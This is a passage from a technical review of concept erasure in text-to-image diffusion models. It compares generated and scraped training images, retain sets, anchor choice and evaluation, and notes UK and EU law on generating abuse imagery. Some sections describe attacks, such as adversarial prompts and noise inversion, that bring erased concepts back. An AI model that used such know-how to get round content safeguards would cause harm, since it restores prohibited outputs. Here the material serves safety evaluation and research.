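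To measure removal, Yu and colleagues compare the pictures before and after. Let $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ be the root-mean-square pixel differences inside and outside the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $C$ measure how well the two regions match in brightness and contrast. With the default weights, their "Entangled" score is

$$\text{Entangled}=\frac{2SC}{S+C},\qquad S=\frac{2\,d_{\text{in}}(1-d_{\text{out}})}{d_{\text{in}}+(1-d_{\text{out}})}$$

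A high score should mean that the object is gone and the background is intact, but the formula measures only how much the pixels changed. Suppose $d_{\text{out}}=0$ and $C=1$. Perfectly removing a grey cat from a grey sofa might give $d_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and a score of 0.50. Replacing a black cat with a white one might give $d_{\text{in}}=0.8$ and a score of 0.94, even though the image still contains a cat.

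The ImageNet results show a similar problem. The score was 0.57 with LoRA at 10% strength and 0.58 at full strength, even though Yu and colleagues found that removal worked only at 90% strength or more. They also report that small changes to a prompt can bring the removed object back. The masks and backgrounds seem more useful than the score, especially for a developer who needs matched pictures with and without an object.

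### Legal limits on collecting and generating

Public image sets can contain illegal material. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the dataset offline. Developers should find out how the publisher of a web-scale set has screened it before downloading any images.

In its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK government confirms that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is illegal, even if they are AI-generated. This rules out using either a collected set or a fixed generated set to erase the concept. Generating examples during training carries a similar risk, even if the program discards them, because the model would be prompted for illegal images. A developer would need legal advice before assuming that partly denoised latents fall outside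 the offence.

The restriction also affects testing. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office says the law stopped companies from testing whether a model could produce abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. The government promised in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers.

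Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations creating a legal defence for authorised testers, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. It covers checking whether technology can create prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so, and doesn't mention training. Permission to test a model may therefore not cover keeping illegal images to train it.

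Under the Act, the offences that the defence can cover include creating a purported intimate image of an adult and requesting that someone create one. Generating a training set of intimate images of real people could therefore be an offence in itself. A developer who wants to erase nudity would be safer with lawful pictures of adults who have consented to this use.

From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Providers may not place such systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, and deployers may not use them for these purposes.

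Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban applies to providers if such output is the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. Consent to intimate images must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. For abuse material, national law may provide a "without right" defence.

The EU prohibition concerns AI systems, so a folder of collected photographs still falls mainly under national criminal law, data protection law and copyright. A provider could offer concept erasure as one of its safeguards, but relying on erasure alone would be risky because attacks can often restore an erased concept.

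When the target concept is child sexual abuse material, a developer can avoid training on images of it by using a text-only edit such as UCE or by erasing a broader lawful concept such as nudity. Testing the result directly would still mean trying to generate illegal images with the model, which in the UK is work for authorised testers.

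## What happened when the two sources were compared directly

Very few studies train the same erasure method on both model-generated and collected images. The most detailed comparison is in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Li, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2025). Its method, Co-Erasing, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion much more thoroughly with generated images than with images scraped from the web. The gap is too large to be due to chance in the test prompts, but the two sets of images differed in more than their source.

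### How Co-Erasing uses a picture

Co-Erasing extends ESD, which pushes the model away from whatever a word adds to its predictions. Li and colleagues argue that a word captures too little of the concept being erased. Prompts containing "rhodesian" or "birth", for example, can produce nudity although neither word refers to it. Co-Erasing therefore gives the model a picture of the concept as well as the word.

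The picture acts as a second prompt. IP-Adapter, a tool that lets Stable Diffusion take pictures as prompts, turns it into four vectors in the same space as the 77 vectors of the text prompt. Each cross-attention layer reads the two separately and adds the results:

$$Z^{\text{att}}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V+\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V'$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text, and $K'$ and $V'$ from the picture. The training target is ESD's reversed guidance, conditioned on both the word and the picture rather than the word alone.

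Each update uses one picture chosen at random from the set. After training, the developer removes the picture branch and the model takes only text, so a correction learned with the word and picture together has to work with the word alone.

Methods that train on a fixed generated set add noise to each picture, so the picture determines which noisy latents training covers. In Co-Erasing, the picture helps determine the direction in which training pushes the prediction, while the latents presumably come from the model itself, as in ESD. An unsuitable picture therefore makes the fixed-set methods train the model on latents it rarely encounters, whereas in Co-Erasing it can push the model away from the wrong thing, such as the bedroom in the background. The comparison below tests pictures used as prompts, so its results may not hold for methods that add noise to them.

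### Picking out the relevant part of a picture

A generated picture of a church often contains trees, and pushing the model away from the whole picture could damage its ability to draw trees. Li and colleagues reduce this risk with a step they call text-guided refinement:

$$c_{\text{image}}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^r K^{r\top}}{\sqrt{d^r}}\right)V^r$$

Here $Q^r$ encodes the picture, while $K^r$ and $V^r$ encode the word for the target. The parts of the word's encoding that best match the picture get the most weight. In Li and colleagues' examples, the word "church" draws attention to the cross and Gothic windows and away from the trees.

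Because the values $V^r$ come from the text, the formula produces a weighted average of the word's own vectors, and the picture only sets the weights. If a word had two vectors and a picture matched them with scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. A different picture might give 0.70 and 0.30, but its visual details could affect the result only through those two numbers. If the program follows the formula exactly, it is hard to see why the source of the pictures should matter much. Li and colleagues have published their code, so anyone relying on the comparison can check whether the program also passes image features into the result.

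### How many pictures, and how they were chosen

Li and colleagues tried sets of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 generated images. For nudity, they found 200 gave a good balance between erasure and the quality of other images. They also used 200 for objects such as churches and parachutes, but only 50 for the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso. Generation time was no obstacle, since one graphics card made one image per second, or 200 in a little over three minutes.

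Most image sets came from a single template, such as "a photo of nudity". "A photo of parachute" rarely produced a parachute, so the program added a random ending such as "in the sky" or "flying". Li and colleagues then used a classifier to discard poor images.

### The result for nudity

For the comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the generated images with images from a scraped collection of pornographic and other sexual content. They measured the share of prompts that still produced nudity, both as written (pre-ASR) and after an attack altered them (ASR). They used FID and CLIP score to measure the quality of images generated from ordinary captions.

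Their appendix omits the number of test prompts, but all four rates match whole numbers of successes out of 118 to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated on the assumption that each rate comes from 118 prompts.

| Measure | Collected images | Generated images | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pre-ASR (lower is better) | 14.40%, or 17 prompts (9.2–21.9%) | 0.85%, or 1 prompt (0.1–4.6%) | 13.6 points (7–21) |
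| ASR (lower is better) | 33.90%, or 40 prompts (26.0–42.8%) | 16.96%, or 20 prompts (11.2–24.7%) | 16.9 points (6–28) |
| FID (lower is better) | 23.89 | 18.77 | 5.12 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.003 |

Neither interval for the difference in success rates includes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts. The calculation treats the two runs as independent. Both runs presumably used the same prompts, in which case comparing the results prompt by prompt would give a more precise estimate, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

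The intervals don't account for randomness in training. Li and colleagues report one result for each source and no repeat runs. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same experiment sometimes has two different results, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The FID after erasing tench, a fish, is 16.06 in one table and 18.34 in another. The two CLIP scores for erasing parachutes are 0.302 and 0.297. On the I2P prompts, the two counts of remaining exposed body parts are 80 and 43 for ESD, and 13 and 4 for Co-Erasing.

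By that standard, the difference of 5.1 in FID is probably real, since it is more than twice the discrepancy for the tench. The collected images' advantage of 0.003 in CLIP score is smaller than the discrepancy for parachutes, so it is no reason to prefer them.

### What else differed between the two sets

Li and colleagues filtered the generated images but don't mention filtering the scraped ones. They filtered with the classifier that the attacks require, which for nudity is apparently NudeNet, and NudeNet also scored the final test. If so, the generated set would contain mainly what NudeNet recognises as nudity, while the scraped set could contain anything its collectors had included.

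The scraped collection has one class for pornography and another labelled "sexy". Li and colleagues don't say which class supplied the training images, how many they used or what captions went with them. The pictures in the "sexy" class may well show clothed people. Pushing the model away from those pictures would do little to remove nudity and could damage ordinary pictures of people, which would raise both ASR and FID. If that happened, labelling the collected images better would have helped more than switching to another source.

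The match between picture and word matters too, because Co-Erasing uses both in every update. Pictures generated from "a photo of nudity" show what the model associates with "nudity". A collected pornographic photograph may show several people in a close-up that the model associates more with other words, and watermarks or heavy compression could add unrelated features.

The effect of variety is harder to predict. Two hundred pictures generated from one template are probably more alike than two hundred scraped ones, and varied examples usually help erasure. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) suggests that variety also helps unlearning in language models. But when the picture serves as a prompt, similar pictures push the model in a consistent direction, which may partly make up for their lack of variety.

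Li and colleagues also chose the number of images based on results with generated images. The best number for scraped images could be different, and nothing in the paper suggests that they looked for it.

### Separating the source from the content

The researchers ran an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time, which helps to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the ablation results for nudity alongside the comparison of sources and an experiment with longer lists of words.

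| Training input | pre-ASR | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word, no images | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 | 0.302 |
| Ten words, no images | 3.39% | 29.66% | 17.83 | 0.296 |
| One word and generated images, no refinement | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 | 0.301 |
| Refined generated images, no word | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 | 0.302 |
| One word and refined generated images | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 | 0.302 |
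| One word and collected images | 14.40% | 33.90% | 23.89 | 0.305 |

Using generated images along with the word more than halved ASR but raised FID from 17.29 to 22.98. Refinement then halved ASR again and lowered FID to 18.77. Both versions used images from the model, so this second change is due to how training used their content. Refinement lowered ASR by 15.6 points and FID by 4.2, almost as large a change as the one from collected to generated images (16.9 and 5.1 points).

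The run with collected images scored close to the run with unrefined generated images on ASR and FID. Li and colleagues don't say whether they refined the collected images. They may not have, or refinement may have worked badly on them, and either would make the image source look more important than it is. But on unaltered prompts, the run with collected images left three times as much nudity as the run with unrefined generated images, so refinement can't easily explain the whole gap between the two sources.

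Other concepts also show that training against everything in a generated image can do a lot of damage. For Van Gogh's style, FID rose from 18.71 with the word alone to 27.19 with unrefined generated images, and refinement brought it down to 17.40. For the tench, the figures in the same order were 17.36, 29.45 and 18.34. Refinement helped least for churches, where FID fell only from 22.43 to 21.15.

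The one-word row needs correcting before it is compared with the others, because its rates fit 29 and 108 successes out of 142 prompts but don't fit a total of 118. Several of the competing methods' nudity results also fit 142, so the baselines and Co-Erasing were apparently tested on different sets of prompts. If the 118 prompts are a subset of the 142, the one-word model's ASR on them must lie between 71% and 92%, so the full method's 16.96% is still a large improvement. On unaltered prompts, though, the one-word model's rate could be anywhere from 4% to 25%, so easier prompts may account for much of the apparent gain. The row for unrefined generated images fits neither total. The comparison of sources isn't affected, because both of its rows fit 118.

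Li and colleagues erased nudity with ESD using no images, only a list of ten related words such as "unclothed" and "erotic". This beat the collected images on every measure except CLIP score. ASR was still falling between seven words (38.13%) and ten (29.66%), and FID rose by only about half a point over the whole range of list lengths. These results hardly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that adding words soon stops helping and harms image quality. A developer considering scraping images for a method like ESD should try a longer list of words first.

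FID and CLIP score on everyday captions can also miss damage to objects that resemble the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* reran Co-Erasing with generated images to erase guns, then tested whether the model could still draw cameras. Co-Erasing scored 39.7%, compared with 68.3% for ESD and 92.5% for the original model. Nobody has published the same test with collected images, so the lower FID doesn't show which source does less harm to objects similar to the target.

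### Whether the feature plot shows a shift that matters

Li and colleagues attribute their result to distribution shift. They plot features of scraped and generated images using t-SNE, which reduces data with many dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. The two sets differ visibly, and Li and colleagues infer that the scraped images don't fully match what the model has learned about the concept.

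The plot can't support that inference by itself. The distance between two groups in a t-SNE plot has no fixed meaning, and a small but consistent difference in resolution or colour can separate them. More importantly, the generated images all come from one short prompt, so they would probably form their own group even if the model could produce every image in the scraped collection from other prompts. Plotting a second generated set, made from varied prompts, would help check this. If the two generated sets separated as clearly as the scraped and generated ones do, the plot would mostly reflect the choice of prompt.

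An experiment would have to link the shift to erasure to show that it matters. For example, a researcher could train one model on the scraped images closest to the generated ones and another on those farthest away, after checking that both groups clearly show the target. If distance from the generated images weakens erasure, the second model should do worse.

Another experiment in the paper has no bearing on whether generated or scraped pictures work better, because it didn't include scraped ones. Li and colleagues gathered pictures of nudity that models still produced after erasure, and found that in CLIP's feature space these were closer to generated pictures of nudity than to the word "nudity". But CLIP tends to place pictures nearer to other pictures than to text, so almost any photograph of a person might have been closer to them than the word was.

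### Distribution shift in both directions

Collected images may show things the model never generates, and a set of generated images may leave out things it can generate. A single measure of the distance between the two sets, such as FID or the gap in a plot, can't distinguish between these problems.

Collected images often differ from the model's own images because the model draws the concept incorrectly. Fuchi and Takagi asked Stable Diffusion for graffiti of R2D2, and even before erasure the pictures didn't match the prompt. Photographs of the film prop would show details that this model may never produce. If an erasure method added noise to these photographs and trained on them, some updates would correct latents that don't occur when the model generates images. Part of the correction would still carry over through the shared weights and the noisiest steps. Collecting more photographs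 from the same source wouldn't help, because they would show the same details.

Generated images have the opposite gap when the prompts are too narrow, as in the invented example of a model that draws a concept mostly as photographs and sometimes as drawings. Li and colleagues found that parts of an erased object sometimes still appeared. They suspect that these parts are only loosely connected to the object's name, so the generated training images didn't include them and training didn't remove them. This is a guess based on a few failures, but it fits the method, because images generated from the word "church" can provide little training on churches that the model draws in response to other words.

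A model may be able to draw some things that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tested this with pictures of an erased concept. For each picture, the researchers ran the generation process backwards to find a starting noise that would lead to it, then ran the erased model forwards from that noise. With every erasure method they tested, the model could still produce the concept this way. Xiang and colleagues report a similar result for STEREO, an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts. Six attacks that search for prompts or text encodings each recovered Van Gogh's style from a STEREO-erased model at most 4% of the time, while an attack without text succeeded 46% of the time.

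These attacks start with a picture of the target, and the noise they find carries information about that picture, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would get. They do show that a set of images generated from prompts, however varied, may not cover everything a model can produce. Collected images could fill some of that gap, since they don't depend on finding the right prompt.

This makes it risky to discard a collected image because it looks unlike the generated set. A drawing of a church may be something the model can't produce, or it may be what the model draws when prompted for a pencil sketch. The developer can check by generating pictures from prompts that describe the collected image. A close match means that the generated set was too narrow. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model can't produce the image, because another prompt might still work.

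### Other direct comparisons

The other comparisons are small, and none clearly agrees with Li and colleagues. Kumari and colleagues found little difference between ten real pictures and generated ones. Fuchi and Takagi preferred real photographs of the Eiffel Tower, but they based this on example pictures without scores. They had originally chosen real photographs on theoretical grounds, because these are closer to the data that a retrained model would lack.

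Both experiments also added noise to the pictures instead of using them as prompts. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding for nudity, but they make it hard to generalize.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on real images of birds and dogs and on generated images of cats. Because both the concept and the image source changed, either could explain a difference in the results. Researchers also still train on collected images without arguing against generated ones. In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), for example, the training set for a style has three UnlearnCanvas pictures for each of 20 objects, or 60 in all.

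A collected image is the obvious choice for erasing a single memorised painting, as an experiment with ESD shows. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the examples that ESD normally generates with the actual image of *The Starry Night*. This erased the painting and had little effect on Van Gogh's broader style or on other memorised artworks. When they erased several paintings together, other memorised artworks began to change too, but pictures that weren't art changed little.

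The real image made the erasure narrower, which is useful for removing a single painting. The experiment can't show whether real images are better or worse than generated ones for erasing a whole style, because it replaced many different examples with one picture. When Kumari and colleagues instead trained on ordinary generated paintings to erase Van Gogh's style, the model could still generate *The Starry Night*. A developer who wants to remove both a style and its most famous paintings has good reason to combine the two sources.

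## Choosing images that protect everything else

Erasing one concept also changes the model's other outputs, because the same weights produce all of them. Most erasure methods therefore add a second term to the loss that keeps those outputs as they were. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give its usual form:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{erase}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(z_0,c)\,\in\,\text{retain set}}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

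The program adds noise to a retain image, then gives the noisy image and its caption to both the frozen original model and the model being trained. It penalises any difference between their predictions.

In VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style without this term, and FID on 30,000 captions of everyday scenes rose from 14.0 to 22.0. With the term, FID rose only to 14.7, and the text-free attack still failed every time.

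Developers have to tune the weight $\lambda$ for each method. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the image network's internal activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Training pushes the features linked to the target towards zero, and a preservation term matches all the other features to those of the frozen original. Image quality degraded severely when the preservation weight was zero. Jiang and colleagues warn that too large a weight can weaken erasure, and they chose 0.02. VisualErase uses 1.0, but the two values aren't comparable because each depends on the scale of the losses it balances.

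### Replayed and collected images

A program can train on a retain image in the ordinary way, with the added noise as the target, instead of matching the frozen original model's prediction. The source of the images matters much more in ordinary training.

The two models are identical at the first update, so the matching penalty is zero for every retain image, generated or collected. The image only determines where the program compares the models. In ordinary training, the best prediction is the average noise over the retain images. If those images differ from what the model has learned, training starts moving the model towards them before erasure has done any damage.

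Suppose that the original model predicts 0.40 for some noisy latent, while the average target over a set of collected photographs is 0.50. If erasure pushes the prediction down to 0.30, matching the original model pulls it back towards 0.40, while ordinary training on the photographs pulls it towards 0.50, past its original value.

Using the original model's own images as retain images largely avoids this problem, because their average answer should be close to what the model already predicts. This technique, called replay, comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing its ability to do old ones. Alvin Heng and Harold Soh introduced replay to concept erasure in *Selective Amnesia* (2023), which combined it with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most to the original model.

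Replay also preserves the model's mistakes. If the original model draws Tokyo Tower with the wrong shape, the erased model will learn to keep drawing it that way. Ordinary training on samples made at high guidance would make the model's images less varied. Matching the original model's predictions reduces this risk, as does generating the retain images at low guidance.

Ordinary training on collected images can help or harm the model. In the CelebA-HQ experiment on data unlearning, more training on the remaining original images improved FID. But *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* reports that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas worsened its FID on everyday captions, and attributes this to the stylised pictures. A developer who wants the model's behaviour to stay the same should therefore use collected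 retain images only with prediction matching. Prediction matching also makes poor captions less harmful, because it compares the two models' predictions for the same caption, even if that caption is inaccurate.

Any retain image that shows the target can undo part of the erasure. Beach photographs, for example, are a risk when the target is nudity. Li and colleagues give this accidental relearning as one reason to avoid retain data altogether. A simpler precaution is to run a detector for the target over the retain set and check the images it flags.

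### Edited counterparts

VisualErase needs no separate retain set. The edited pictures that replace the target keep the layout and objects of their sources, so they can also show the model what to preserve.

Xiang and colleagues extract a soft-edge map and a depth map from each source picture and use both to guide Stable Diffusion's image editor, so that the edits match their sources. For a face, the program edits only a masked region around it and restores every pixel outside the mask from the source. Xiang and colleagues made six candidate edits of each of the 50 photographs of Taylor Swift. A celebrity detector did not recognize her in any of the 300 edits, and they kept the most natural-looking one for each photograph.

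They also tried a commercial GPT-based image generator, which refused to edit a photograph of Swift. Given only descriptions of the scenes, it produced convincing pictures but changed the pose, viewpoint and placement of objects. Pairing those pictures with the originals would have trained the diffusion model to make changes unrelated to her identity.

VisualErase's retention loss may conflict with its erasure loss. The retention loss pairs each edited counterpart with the source prompt half the time and with an empty prompt otherwise. If the source prompt names Van Gogh, the frozen original model's prediction for a very noisy realistic scene will still lean towards a Van Gogh painting. At that noise level, the painting and its edited copy are almost the same input, so the retention loss partly preserves what the erasure loss is meant to remove. The attacks' failure suggests this did little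 harm, but a neutral caption for the edited picture would avoid the conflict.

The counterparts are realistic scenes and include no paintings by artists such as Monet, so they give little direct protection to the styles most like Van Gogh's. Xiang and colleagues measured side effects only on everyday captions, which wouldn't reveal damage to those styles.

Retain images can't fully make up for a poor choice of weights to train. With the same counterparts and losses, updating only the keys and values in the cross-attention layers gave an FID of 21.1, while updating only the self-attention layers gave 14.2. That gap is nearly as large as the gap between training with and without the retention loss.

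### Protection without retain images

AEGIS replaces the retain set with a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the old ones:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{orig}}\|^2$$

This treats every weight alike, unlike the penalty in VDU. A small change to an important weight can therefore do a lot of damage while adding little to the loss.

AEGIS also prevents the penalty from working against erasure. If the retention update conflicts with the erasure update, AEGIS removes the conflicting part of the retention update. Suppose the erasure update for two weights is (2, 0) and the retention update is (−1, 1). AEGIS changes the retention update to (0, 1), so the combined step is (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The penalty doesn't slow erasure and limits only movement in other directions, so it can't prevent damage to another concept if the erasure direction itself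 causes that damage.

For erasure, AEGIS searches for a text encoding near the centre of a whole group of related words and pushes the model away from it. ESD pushes the model away from a single word, such as "nudity", and leaves related words such as "erotic" largely unaffected. In a preliminary test, adding the AEGIS search to ESD lowered the UDA attack's success rate from 76% to 26%. Li and colleagues report that the full method matches or improves on the FID and CLIP scores of other advanced erasure methods. A weight penalty is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer with no suitable retain images, but it can't give extra protection to a chosen concept.

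TILDE starts from a definition of what the erased model should produce. George and colleagues look for the distribution closest to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, that keeps the average evidence of the target below a limit. For a prompt $y$ and picture $x$, the solution is

$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

The penalty $E(x)$ is zero when the picture's CLIP similarity to the target is below a threshold and rises steeply above it. $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

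Suppose that for the prompt "a painting of a wheat field", the original model produces a Van Gogh 60% of the time, an Impressionist painting 30% and a watercolour 10%. If the penalty multiplies the probability of each Van Gogh by 0.01, the shares become 1.5%, 73.9% and 24.6%. Impressionist paintings are still three times as common as watercolours. An anchor such as "watercolour" would instead have put most of the probability on watercolours.

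For a prompt that never produces the target, TILDE's ideal distribution is exactly the original model's, so samples from the frozen original come from the ideal distribution. This is the clearest theoretical argument for replay. TILDE, however, stores no images. Its training prompts include ones related and unrelated to the target, and when a partly denoised image scores below the threshold, the loss encourages the model to denoise it as the original would.

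The threshold therefore serves the same purpose as a retain set, and it depends on CLIP scores. If a Monet scores above the threshold for "Van Gogh style", TILDE suppresses it too. A developer should check the scores of closely related concepts before training.

### Which concepts to include

The concepts that most need protection are usually those closest to the target. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by erasing ten concepts with five kinds of anchor, keeping everything else the same. The table shows how much the model's response to each group of concepts fell, relative to its level before erasure.

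| Kind of anchor | Example for "corgi" | Target | Close neighbours | Random concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another name for the target | Welsh corgi | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.22% |
| Looks similar | Shiba Inu | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| General term or empty prompt | dog | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.28% |
| Sibling | poodle | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| Unrelated | banana | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.44% |

Close neighbours lost 6 to 10 times as much as random concepts, whichever anchor was used. But the figures for random concepts may be too low because they average gains and losses. Zhang and colleagues also counted only the losses, over a wider pool of concepts, and found an average loss of 1.3% for the sibling anchor.

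Unrelated anchors damaged neighbours most, but they also suppressed the target most. The neighbours' loss was 18% of the target's fall with an unrelated anchor and 15% with a sibling. On these figures the sibling still has an advantage, but it is smaller than in the raw losses.

SELECT chooses an anchor and a retain set. A language model lists siblings of the target, which belong to the same category but lack its defining features. SELECT discards the candidates most strongly associated with the same words as the target, then ranks the rest by how natural the prompts sound with each candidate's name in them. The best candidate becomes the anchor and the next few become the retain set. For "corgi", the anchor was "dachshund" and the retain set was poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug.

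These rules make more sense for an anchor than for a retain set. A neighbour that shares many associations with the target makes a poor anchor because it can bring the target back. The erasure is also likely to damage that neighbour, but SELECT discards it at the first step, so it can't enter the retain set. How natural a prompt sounds is also little help in identifying which concepts are at risk. A developer could instead run a short trial erasure, see which related concepts get worse, and generate retain images for those.

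In the main test, Zhang and colleagues erased nine objects using SPEED, a method that edits weights by formula. They compared SELECT with the fixed anchor "ground" and a retain set of unrelated concepts. With SELECT, a classifier still recognised the target in 0.5% of pictures, compared with 35.6% for the fixed anchor. It recognised neighbours 92.5% of the time with SELECT and 91.6% with the fixed anchor.

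SELECT therefore erased far more without further harm to the neighbours. It's unclear how much the retain set contributed, because the anchor also changed and Zhang and colleagues show the retain set's separate effect only in example pictures. The tested neighbours may be the same ones in the retain set, in which case the test provides little evidence about neighbours outside it. SPEED uses concept names instead of pictures, but those names could be used as prompts to generate a retain set of images.

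Choosing neighbours becomes harder when a developer erases many similar concepts together, because an actor who would make a good retain example for one request may be the target of another. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when erasing 100 celebrities, so they resorted to a fixed list of 100 others to keep. The detector recognised the celebrities on that list slightly less often when MACE used SELECT's anchors (76.9%) than when MACE used "a person" (79.0%). The developer should at least check the retain list against every pending request.

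A retain set doesn't have to be large to protect general image quality. VisualErase used only 50 counterparts for Taylor Swift and drew each about 80 times during training, yet FID on everyday captions was 13.8 afterwards, compared with 14.0 before. Matching predictions probably makes the model less likely to memorise these repeated pictures, because each draw uses new noise and the training target comes from the frozen original model. But 50 portraits can't represent every other singer. Once the basic set is in place, adding new concepts will probably help more than adding pictures of the same ones.

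A retain set of only neighbouring concepts isn't enough, because users mostly ask for things unrelated to the target. A sensible set would mix close neighbours with varied everyday prompts. The developer should keep some of each out of training to test later whether the protection extends beyond the training prompts.

### Whether repair can be enough

*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* argues that retain terms are "inherently insufficient" because damage is hard to find and a retain set covers only a small part of what a large model can generate. The paper recommends an erasure loss that does less damage in the first place.

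Its method, MiM-MU, starts from the probability that a picture $x$ shows the target $c$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, so the target's name carries no information about the picture when the two distributions are equal. MiM-MU therefore trains the model to respond to the target's name as the frozen original responds to an empty prompt:

$$L=\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{target}})-\varepsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big\|^2$$

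This is ESD's loss with the strength $\eta$ set to zero, applied to stored pictures of the target. It removes what the name adds without pushing the model in the opposite direction. An earlier method, SDD, matches the empty-prompt prediction of the model being trained, and that prediction drifts during training. On UnlearnCanvas, SDD's FID was 70.4, compared with 49.1 for MiM-MU.

The paper's main comparison is with SalUn, which trains on images of other concepts as well as the target:

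| Test | SalUn, with retain images | MiM-MU, without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased style no longer recognised | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| Other styles still recognised | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| FID on everyday captions (37.3 before erasure) | 49.7 | 34.4 |
| First style still erased after six requests | 64% | 100% |
| Other content still recognised after six requests | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| Similar bird species still recognised | 78.3% | 47.5% |

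The result for everyday captions supports the warning about coverage. SalUn's retain images came from UnlearnCanvas, and they protected content from that set much better than they did ordinary scenes. MiM-MU scored better than the original model, which the paper counts as a recovery from the earlier fine-tuning on stylised pictures, but even an improvement is a side effect for a developer who wants nothing else to change.

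The comparison can't show that retain terms are insufficient in principle, because SalUn and MiM-MU also erase in different ways. MiM-MU removed less of the target in the single-style test, which may partly explain why it did less damage. A better test would train each method with and without the same retain images. VisualErase comes closer to this, and its retention loss removed 7.3 of the 8 points that erasure had added to FID. Its realistic counterparts resemble everyday scenes, so this is evidence that a retain term can work well on similar content, but it doesn't show that the term protects everything.

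The bird species results are the clearest evidence against relying on a gentle erasure loss alone. SalUn, trained on pictures of the neighbouring species, kept 78.3% of them recognisable, while MiM-MU kept fewer than half. MiM-MU's score on other content also fell from 90.9% after the first of six requests to 67.5% after the last. For targets with close neighbours, a developer should add retain images of those neighbours even when using a gentler loss.

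## Measuring whether the concept is gone

Tests of erasure differ in how much they do to bring the concept back. The simplest test prompts the erased model with the concept's name, and the most demanding one briefly retrains the model. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The concept's own name | The name no longer produces the concept | Every other wording |
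| Paraphrases and indirect prompts | The tested wordings don't produce it either | Wordings that nobody thought of |
| Many random starting noises | The pass wasn't luck with one starting point | Prompts outside the test set |
| Prompts altered to provoke the concept | The attacks in the test failed | Other attacks, and routes that use no text |
| Checks of internal representations | The network didn't rebuild the concept from the hints in the test | Other hints and other parts of the network |
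| Brief retraining | The concept didn't return within a set number of steps | Longer training, or different pictures |

Stronger tests also give the model more help, so a failed test is harder to interpret. A model that draws Grumpy Cat when prompted with her name has clearly kept the concept, but one that draws her only after retraining on her photographs may have learned her appearance from them.

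### Detectors and their mistakes

A person could judge a hundred pictures, but most tests involve thousands, so they rely on a detector. The success rates with an attack (ASR) and without one (pre-ASR) therefore include the detector's mistakes.

To check whether an object has been erased, researchers mostly use an image classifier such as ResNet-50, which assigns every picture to one of 1,000 categories, even if the picture is a meaningless texture. Nudity detectors such as NudeNet look for exposed body parts and give each a confidence score, so the result depends on the threshold and on which body parts count. CLIP accuracy is the share of pictures that CLIP matches more closely to the target's description than to any other description in a list. Leaving similar concepts off the list can inflate the result. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that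 the scores for Seurat's style were sensitive to whether "pointillism" was one of the labels.

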